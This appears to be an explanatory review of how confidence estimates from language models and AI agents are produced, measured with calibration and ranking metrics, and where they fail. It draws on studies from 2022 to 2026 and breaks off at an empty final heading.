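# Where Confidence Estimates from Language Models and AI Agents Fail

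## What a confidence estimate is and how it can fail

A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that an answer is right or that a task will succeed. A user can ask for one from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher can also compute one from the probabilities inside the model, or from how often repeated attempts agree. Since about 2022, a growing body of research has examined whether these numbers match how often the model is right, so that answers given 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The first studies looked at single answers. Most recent ones look at agents, which are systems in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter.

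The standard for judging confidence estimates is much older than language models. Rain should fall on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, and the score that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts is still used for language models.

People and programs act on confidence estimates. A system can accept the model's answer when the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise ask the user a question, look something up, stop, or pass the case to a human. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that works this way when preparing quotes for business customers, with thresholds chosen to meet a target error rate and a human as the last stage. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that overrate their own knowledge and skip tools they need, and models that underrate it and waste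 time and money calling tools for questions they could have answered unaided. The paper also distinguishes confidence, which concerns one specific answer and helps decide whether to accept it, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread of belief over all possible answers and helps decide whether to abstain or use a tool.

### Four ways of getting the number

The simplest method is verbalized confidence, in which the prompt asks the model for a probability along with its answer. The plainest prompt tested in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." This method works in any chat interface and adds only a few words of output. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses a slightly different form for agents. The model sees the record of its own work, guesses yes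 or no on whether the task succeeded, and states the probability that this guess is correct. If the guess is no, the confidence in success is one minus the stated probability.

A token-probability score skips the asking. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token as it goes. If an answer has $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$, two common scores are the product and its length-normalized version:

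$$\mathrm{SP}=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j,\qquad \mathrm{LNSP}=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Big)^{1/L}.$$

Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, while the normalized score stays at 0.9, so the choice between them determines how heavily a long answer is penalized for its length. Both require access to the token probabilities, but no further call to the model. Neither measures whether an answer is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the sentence is false. A score can also be low when the model is not uncertain about the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so a model that divides probability between them can wrongly appear uncertain.

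Consistency scores work from the outside. The researcher runs the same question $M$ more times with some randomness switched on and counts how many of the new answers $\hat Y_i$ match the original answer $\tilde Y$:

$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\hat Y_i=\tilde Y\}.$$

If seven of ten sampled answers match, the confidence estimate is 0.7. A model that makes the same mistake every time therefore gets an estimate of 1.0. The method needs only the text of the answers, but each sample takes as much computation as answering again, so an agent must repeat the entire task for each one.

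P(True) combines asking the model about its answer with measuring its probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question again with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True". It requires one more call to the model and, like the token-probability scores, access to the model's probabilities.

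Limited access and cost rule out many confidence estimation methods in practice. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compares the families on these grounds and concludes that prompting for a number is the only practical option for an agent built on a commercial model. Most commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities, sampling $N$ times at each of $T$ steps requires on the order of $N \times T$ paid calls, and a separately trained predictor needs labelled runs. This conclusion is a little too strict. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained token probabilities through commercial interfaces, including gpt-4o-mini's, and consistency scores don't need token probabilities, so the obstacle to using those scores is price. Access and cost still limit the choice of method, however, and *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) starts from the same constraints.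 Its estimator reads one finished run and needs no privileged access to the model, repeated runs or labelled training data.

### From a model to an agent

An agent has other parts besides the model, and each part can affect the estimate. The model produces text, and a program called the harness prompts it, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, uses "harness" only for this loop and calls the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format "scaffolding". Anthropic's guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the two words as synonyms and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The tool environment is outside both and consists of the tools, the data, any simulated users, the rules the agent must follow, and the test that decides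 whether it succeeded.

That test checks the state of the world. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent can mistakenly report a booking, and a confidence estimate that tracks the quality of the closing message may have little to do with whether the reservation exists.

The best-known harness design is the ReAct loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced. The model alternates a written thought, an action, and the observation that the action returns. One of the demonstrations that they wrote by hand, to show the model the format, asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The only tools are a Wikipedia search, a lookup of a phrase within the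 page, and a command that submits the final answer. The run goes like this:

1. The first thought lays out a plan: find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns a short description that does not mention an eastern sector.
2. A lookup of "eastern sector" on the same page returns the fact that it extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns only the remark that the name covers two distinct land regions.
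4. The next thought settles on the American one, and a search for "High Plains (United States)" returns a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The agent submits that range and the run ends.

A harness could record a confidence estimate at any of these points. The third is the interesting one, since the tool has just returned something of no use and the agent may or may not recover. What should a number recorded there predict? *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) answers that it should be the probability that the whole run succeeds, given everything so far:

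$$c_t\approx\Pr(Y=1\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The alternative is the probability that the current step is correct. The difficulty there is that many routes can lead to the same goal, so "the correct step" often has no clear meaning, while the final outcome does. The agent in that study writes its confidence from 0 to 100 next to every action.

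Even the label for a run's final outcome can be wrong. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed ReAct runs of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on questions that require several Wikipedia passages. They attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, including loops of repeated actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the agent's answer was right but didn't exactly match the stored one. A high confidence estimate on those runs would wrongly count as overconfidence.

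### Two properties and how to measure them

A confidence estimate can be good in two respects, which Xiong and colleagues treat as separate tasks. Most later confusion comes from assuming that an estimate that is good in one respect is also good in the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success. Formally, a confidence estimate $c$ is calibrated if $\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that it takes, where $Y=1$ means success. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures, regardless of how high or low confidence is overall.

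The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. Sort the $n$ cases into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $I_b$, take the absolute difference between the success rate and the mean confidence, then average over the bins in proportion to their size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|I_b|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(I_b)-\mathrm{conf}(I_b)\,\big|.$$

The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

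The measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0).$$

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 no skill. Below 0.5 the ranking runs backwards.

The Brier score mixes both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

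$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2.$$

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it. With $\bar y$ for the overall success rate, and with $n_k$ cases at confidence value $c_k$ of which a share $\bar y_k$ succeed,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The first term penalizes miscalibration. The second, called resolution, rewards giving different values to groups of cases that succeed at different rates. The last depends only on the tasks.

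Selective prediction is the use of all this: the system answers only when confidence reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of cases it then answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\gamma)=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\{c_i\ge\gamma\},\qquad \mathrm{risk}(\gamma)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1\{c_i\ge\gamma\}(1-Y_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf 1\{c_i\ge\gamma\}}.$$

Raising the threshold should lower the risk but also reduce coverage. Whether the risk falls depends on discrimination, how well the confidence estimates separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibration matters when someone has to pick the threshold in advance.

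### Ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds at four, and reports 0.9 confidence on each. Its mean confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.5, and the ECE is also 0.5 because all the estimates fall in one bin. Every success has the same confidence as every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Recalibration fits a map from raw confidence to observed success rates on labelled cases. Here every raw value is 0.9 and the observed success rate is 0.4, so the map sends 0.9 to 0.4. The ECE falls to zero, which means the new forecast is perfectly calibrated. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because every task still has the same confidence, so the forecast doesn't distinguish the four tasks that went well from the rest.

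Suppose an uncaught failure costs 10 units and a human check costs 2. Accepting a result with success probability $p$ has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, so accepting costs less than checking only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. This reasoning goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. The table applies the 0.8 threshold to five sets of estimates for the same ten tasks.

| Confidence on the 4 successes | Confidence on the 6 failures | Mean confidence minus success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Total cost |
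|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.84 | 0.94 | +0.50 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.34 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 | 12 |

If the estimator assigns 0.9 to every result, the system accepts all ten, including the six failures. Assigning 0.4 to every result makes the system send all ten to a human, which reduces the total loss from 60 units to 20. Calibration is therefore useful even without discrimination, but the agent can no longer act on any result autonomously. Only the estimator in the last row, which assigns 0.85 to the successes and 0.10 to the failures, lets the system accept the four good results and check the other six. Its ECE of 0.12 is worse than that of the constant 0.4 forecast, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the constant forecast despite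 its higher loss.

In the third row, the failures have higher confidence than the successes. The mean is still 0.9, but the AUROC is 0 because every failure outranks every success. A stricter threshold makes matters worse, because at 0.9 the system accepts six results, all wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from every value, as in the fourth row, lowers the mean to the success rate but leaves the order unchanged. No recalibration that preserves order can correct the ranking. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits the best non-decreasing curve, would return 0.4 for every task here, the same as the constant forecast.

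The reversed estimates are still informative. They separate successes from failures completely, and their resolution term in the Brier score equals that of the last row. Someone could correct the ranking by flipping it, but only if they knew beforehand that it was backwards and could rely on it staying that way.

The example also assumes fixed prices, but Lin and colleagues point out that two runs with the same risk of failure may call for different treatment. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. The researchers therefore separate the probability of failure, which is all a confidence estimate supplies, from intervention advantage, the expected benefit of stepping in at a given moment compared with letting the agent carry on.

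### Five kinds of failure

The failure in the first row is overconfidence, where mean confidence is higher than the observed success rate. Researchers report it more often than any other failure, and it is the easiest to correct if labelled cases from the same setting are available. Underconfidence, the opposite error, can be corrected the same way.

The estimates in the first two rows lack discrimination because they are constant. Recalibration cannot fix this, since any function of a constant is also constant, so a different signal is needed.

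Reversed rankings like those in the third and fourth rows do occur in practice, with AUROC values well below 0.5. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on customer-service and other tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the sequence probability of the agent's first action gave an AUROC of 0.23, while averaging the same score over all the turns of a run gave 0.73. The direction of the signal therefore depended on how the turns were combined, which many users would regard as a technical detail. Bouchard and Chauhan's intervals are often wide, and this is one result from a large table, so it deserves some caution.

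Saturation means that nearly all values sit at one end of the scale. Xiong and colleagues saw early signs of it in 2023, when models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. It has persisted in much stronger models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of items and used only 17 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. The question's format also seems to matter. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number up to 5.

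Saturation overlaps with lack of discrimination but is not the same thing. The AUROC values in *Rescaling confidence* remain fairly high because the minority of answers below the ceiling are wrong more often. If an estimator in the ten-task example gives 1.0 to all four successes and two of the six failures, and 0.8 to the other four failures, its AUROC is 0.83. But no threshold can bring the error rate of the accepted results below one third, since the two failures at 1.0 are indistinguishable from the four successes, so the estimator cannot meet the needs of a user who requires an error rate of 5%. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of small models that anyone can download, classes saturation as a failure of validity rather than calibration, because once the values have collapsed to the ceiling, later processing cannot recover the order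 among the items.

The last kind is failure to transfer, in which an estimator works in one setting but fails in another. It does not show up in any one set of ten tasks. In an early case, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering, the probability that it would get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers per question to obtain the labels. After they trained the model only on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to complete a story. Its scores on LAMBADA were uniformly low, so it was underconfident. When they added story completion, arithmetic and programming to the training, the AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.853.

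Arithmetic gave a different result in the same experiment. The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after the broader training. The ranking had largely carried over, and much of the failure was in the level of confidence. Anyone who reports that an estimator "transfers" therefore has to say whether they checked its ranking or its level. With agents, the setting can change in more ways, including a new harness, a new tool or a longer task.

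### Missing knowledge, ambiguous requests and faulty tools

None of these measures explains why an estimate is low. Statisticians traditionally distinguish two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or computation can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself. In the Bayesian version one imagines many possible models $\theta$, each weighted by how well it fits the data, and splits the total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

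$$H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term on the right is the average spread within each model, which is the aleatoric part. The second measures how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic part. Lin and colleagues observe that a deployed language model is a single model, so there are no other models to compare it with. Taken literally, the formula then counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, or noise, even where the model clearly lacks knowledge.

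The distinction is still useful because the two cases call for different actions. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer to someone who knows. If the request is ambiguous, searching won't help, and the agent should ask the user. The agent can't tell which case it is in from a single low confidence number. In Matsnev's example, a shopping agent may be unsure because many similar products fit the description, or because the user asked for a shirt without naming a colour or size. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the chosen action and its uncertainty about the request, and ask the user when the uncertainty passes a threshold. On a set of household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right time (a combined measure of missed and needless questions) by 73% over a single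 confidence number, averaged across five models.

*Position* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) questions whether the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty suits agents at all. Users often leave out much of the information an agent needs, and even the task may be unclear at the start. The paper calls this underspecification uncertainty and proposes studying how agents detect and communicate it rather than classifying it as aleatoric or epistemic. This is a reasonable objection, because whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on what the agent is able to do. If a user leaves out their shirt size, for example, the agent can reduce its uncertainty only if it can ask.

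Tools make this problem sharper. A search may return an outdated page, or a database interface may drop half the records, even when the request is clear and the model's own knowledge has no gap. To the agent, the error first looks like noise because it arrives with the observation. But the agent can repeat the query or compare a second source, and if that removes the noise, the noise was reducible. For this reason, Lin and colleagues put tools and environments in their own category, alongside errors that accumulate over a run and errors that one agent takes over from another. In the third step of the High Plains run, the agent could at least react to the empty result. If it had instead received a well-formed page with the wrong elevation, it would have had no evident reason to lower its estimate.

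## 2022 to 2024: Confidence in single answers, and how far the early results still hold

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token of text. They lettered the options of multiple-choice questions, as in "(A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson", and measured the probability the model gave each letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, the probabilities the largest model gave to answers roughly matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Calibration was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

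The lettered options account for much of this result. They make each answer a single token, so the model cannot split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They also let the model compare concrete answers, which is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above" on a set of exam questions, accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely even after seeing 20 examples.

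P(True) requires that harder judgement. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples repaired much of the calibration but improved the AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped clearly on short answers and less on code and worked mathematics. Models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models. So the well-known conclusion that models "mostly know what they know" depended on a large model without assistant training, a favourable format and, for self-judgement, some examples.

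### After training on human feedback

Most people use models that have had further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, whereas RLHF rewards it for putting its probability on the preferred answer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked one RLHF model and found it very poorly calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after further training.

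The remedy in the Anthropic experiment was simple. Raising the temperature $T$ flattens a probability distribution:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities of two options from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. The same temperature largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations, which suggests that the training had mostly distorted the level of confidence. The researchers warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

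Later work suggests that the miscalibration comes from optimizing for preference rather than from training a model to follow instructions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version further trained to imitate example answers, and that version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation training use a proper loss, meaning one that a model minimizes by giving the true probabilities, and DPO does not.

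However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models with post-training had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the Qwen3 base models, with three estimation methods and at every size tested. This result covers only one model family, but it shows that post-training does not always make confidence estimates worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies a confound in the older comparisons. Researchers had always tested the tuned models in the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user, so the format changed along with the training.

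*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports a different pattern. It uses a consistency score to compare a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF. The calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, while the AUROC dropped from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. That loss would be worse than the one Anthropic saw, because adjusting the temperature can't restore a ranking. But the test had only 200 questions per task, and the appendix gives the same starting figures for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, so the comparison may be between two tuned models.

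When a model's confidence level is wrong, a base model can help correct it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small pre-trained model as the reference for a post-trained one and needs no labelled answers. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Asking for a number

If training has distorted a model's probabilities, one can ask the model to state its confidence instead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, using 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. On trivia, asking cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 and GPT-4's from 0.078 to 0.024. On the science questions, asking cut ChatGPT's ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses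 with a probability for each cut it to 0.065. Psychologists had already found that people also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with what this report calls a consistency score, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, because most of the companies did not release token probabilities. Stated confidence did better, mainly on calibration. People often cite the paper as showing that stated confidence beats a model's internal probabilities, which this comparison did not test. The paper also measured how accuracy rises as a system drops its least confident answers, which depends on ranking. On trivia, switching to stated confidence lowered that measure from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2, and hardly changed it for ChatGPT.

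Xiong and colleagues found a similar split in the same year. Better prompts, such as asking for several guesses or for a confidence at each step of the reasoning, could greatly reduce the ECE, though the benefit shrank as models became more capable. Telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard, but sampling several answers and measuring their agreement helped. Methods that need only the text had an AUROC of 0.522, compared with 0.605 for methods that read the model's probabilities. The gap is narrow, as they say, but neither figure is much better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

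The good calibration figures of 2023 have not held on harder questions. Matta and colleagues tested a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that strong models often get wrong. Nearly all its stated confidence was close to 1. Its root mean square calibration error, which weights large gaps more heavily than the ECE does, was 0.778. I don't think this contradicts the earlier result, because a model that gives 0.9 confidence for every answer looks well calibrated on trivia it mostly knows and badly calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong. Even in 2023, GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA was 0.350.

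Recalibration can correct the overall level of confidence here too. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) examines models that label texts for researchers. When GPT-5-mini rated the humour of edited headlines, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.329, which isotonic regression on labelled examples reduced to 0.028. The Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235. A constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the recalibrated confidence matched accuracy closely on average but was little help in deciding which labels to trust.

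### Entropy over meanings

Token probabilities count different wordings as different answers, and Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a way round this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second model checks.
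3. Add up the probability in each group $C_k$ and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_k \hat p(C_k\mid x)\,\log \hat p(C_k\mid x).$$

Suppose a model's ten sampled answers come in five wordings, two of each. If all five wordings mean "Paris", there is one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If three wordings name one drug target and two name another, the two groups hold 60% and 40% of the samples and the semantic entropy is 0.67. Entropy over the wordings is 1.61 in both cases. Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score with no fixed upper limit, though, so someone who needs a probability still has to recalibrate it.

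Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). They also applied it to GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people. They broke each biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

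The method targets confabulations, defined as wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. For instance, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes another. An error that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time has an entropy of 0, the same as a correct answer repeated every time. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When one answer gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another only as 1998, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

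As of 2026, semantic entropy is one of several good methods. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared it with other methods on twelve models that answer questions about images. Across all benchmarks, semantic entropy and P(True) both had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. A version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups reached 0.74. On multiple-choice questions, ten samples usually fell into only one or two groups, which gave semantic entropy little information. On those questions, the highest token entropy in one additional answer, generated at temperature 1, did almost as well as the best method with about a fifth of the computation. Its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when it was measured at the low temperature people normally use for answering.

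Farquhar and colleagues suspected in 2024 that P(True) would catch up as models grew, and it has. In the largest models that Seifi and colleagues tested, with 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(True) scored 0.76 on long answers, while the best sampling method scored 0.72. No method was good enough to rely on alone. If a system may get 20% of its accepted answers wrong, a perfect ranking would let these models answer roughly three quarters of the questions, but the best single method let them answer 46%.

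### Four methods on one small model

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, October 2025) compares the main approaches on text. It tests Llama 3.2 3B on yes/no questions (BoolQ), questions about a given passage (SQuAD), trivia and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The fourth method, CoCoA, multiplies the negative logarithm of the answer's probability by the average dissimilarity between the answer and ten further samples. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

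| Test | Stated confidence, one answer | Sequence probability | Agreement of five samples | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.203 / 0.673 | not listed | 0.160 / 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.062 / 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.134 / 0.793 | 0.167 / 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 / 0.548 | 0.104 / 0.838 | not listed | 0.081 / 0.786 |

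Stated confidence was the worst method for ranking answers on every test. The model answered 65% of the mathematics problems correctly, but its average stated confidence was 98.8%. Weighting five stated confidence scores by how much the answers agreed raised the AUROC on these problems to 0.736. However, mean confidence fell to 47% while accuracy was 78%, so the estimates went from too high to too low.

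Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. The table only partly supports this, since plain sequence probability ranks the mathematics answers better and ties with CoCoA on trivia. CoCoA also can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, because identical samples bring the dissimilarity, and therefore the product, to 0. The ECE values for sequence probability and CoCoA need some care, because the researchers rescaled these scores using the lowest and highest values in each test set. The confidence in one answer therefore depends on which other questions are in the set. All of these results come from one small model.

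### Confidence and the laws of probability

An estimate can match success rates on average and still not behave like a probability. Matta and colleagues tested this directly, with rules that any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy. Take a question in two parts, such as "In which country was the director of *Jaws* born?" Let $x$ be the whole question, $x_1$ the part about who directed the film, and $x_2$ the part about where that person was born, with the right name supplied. Then, writing $c(x,y)$ for the confidence in a particular answer $y$ and $c(x)$ for the confidence in the model's best answer,

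$$\sum_y c(x,y)=1,\qquad c(x)=c(x_1)\,c(x_2\mid x_1),\qquad c(x)\le c(x_2\mid x_1).$$

The confidences in all rival answers must add up to 1. Confidence for a whole question must equal the product of the confidences for its parts. Under the entailment rule, confidence for the whole question must never exceed confidence for the second part, because anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer that part. A person who bet at prices that break such rules could lose money whatever happened.

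They compared stated confidence, a version of P(True) they call logit-based, and a consistency score named SliCK, which is the share of 16 samples that give the same answer. Stated and logit-based confidence failed the sum rule badly. The stated confidences in the different answers to one question added up to about 6 on average. Stated confidence came close to passing the other two tests, missing the product rule by only 0.060 on average and breaking the entailment rule on only 4.9% of questions. It did so because its values were saturated. When every value is near 1, the product rule is roughly 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0, so an estimator that had learned nothing would also pass if it always gave values near 1.

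SliCK was much more useful than the other two. Its AUROC was 0.825, against 0.559 and 0.596 for the others, and its calibration error was 0.251. It satisfies the sum rule automatically, because shares of samples add up to 1. But it broke the entailment rule on 31% of questions, and it deviated from the product rule by 0.257 on average, about as much as logit-based confidence did (0.268).

Matta and colleagues interpret this as incoherence in the model that saturated estimators hide. They also allow that the variety in a model's samples may not reflect its beliefs. Chance probably contributes too. If a model's true share is 0.8 for both the whole question and its second part, and each is sampled 16 times, the whole question will score higher than the part about two times in five. Noise of that size does not easily explain an average deviation of 0.257 from the product rule, so some of the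 inconsistency is real, but 31% probably overestimates it.

### Warnings and missing answers

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) modified 500 medical exam questions in two ways. To simulate ambiguity, they left the question unchanged and added a note, such as a warning that the scenario might contain "ambiguous or partially missing information". In a separate experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

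The warnings had little effect on confidence. Under the strongest one, GPT-4o's mean confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.895 and GPT-5's from 0.809 to 0.798. The researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, which seems unfair. The questions were as clear as before, accuracy stayed about the same, and it is sensible for a model to ignore an unfounded warning. The experiment measures how models react to warnings of ambiguity, and the results could differ for questions that really have two readings.

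Deleting the answer had a much larger effect. The last three columns of the table refer to that experiment.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.809 | 0.040 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.909 | 0.119 | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.901 | 0.193 | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
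| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 0.908 | 0.171 | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 0.987 | 0.489 | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was very well calibrated on the ordinary questions. When the correct option was removed, it still picked a wrong one four times in five, and its confidence fell by only 0.12 while its success rate fell by more than 0.6. Still, it was less likely than the other models to be wrong with high confidence. The Llama figures are unreliable, because elsewhere the paper reports a total error rate for that model that is lower than its rate of confident errors, which is impossible.

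This is similar to the "none of the above" result of 2022, and four years of progress have not removed the problem. The wording of the new option may exaggerate it, because the questions contained enough information but the correct answer was missing from the options, so a model that knew the answer had no truthful option to choose. Still, a confidence estimate of 0.69 for an option the model had good grounds to reject is not much use to a doctor.

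### Newer, larger and reasoning models

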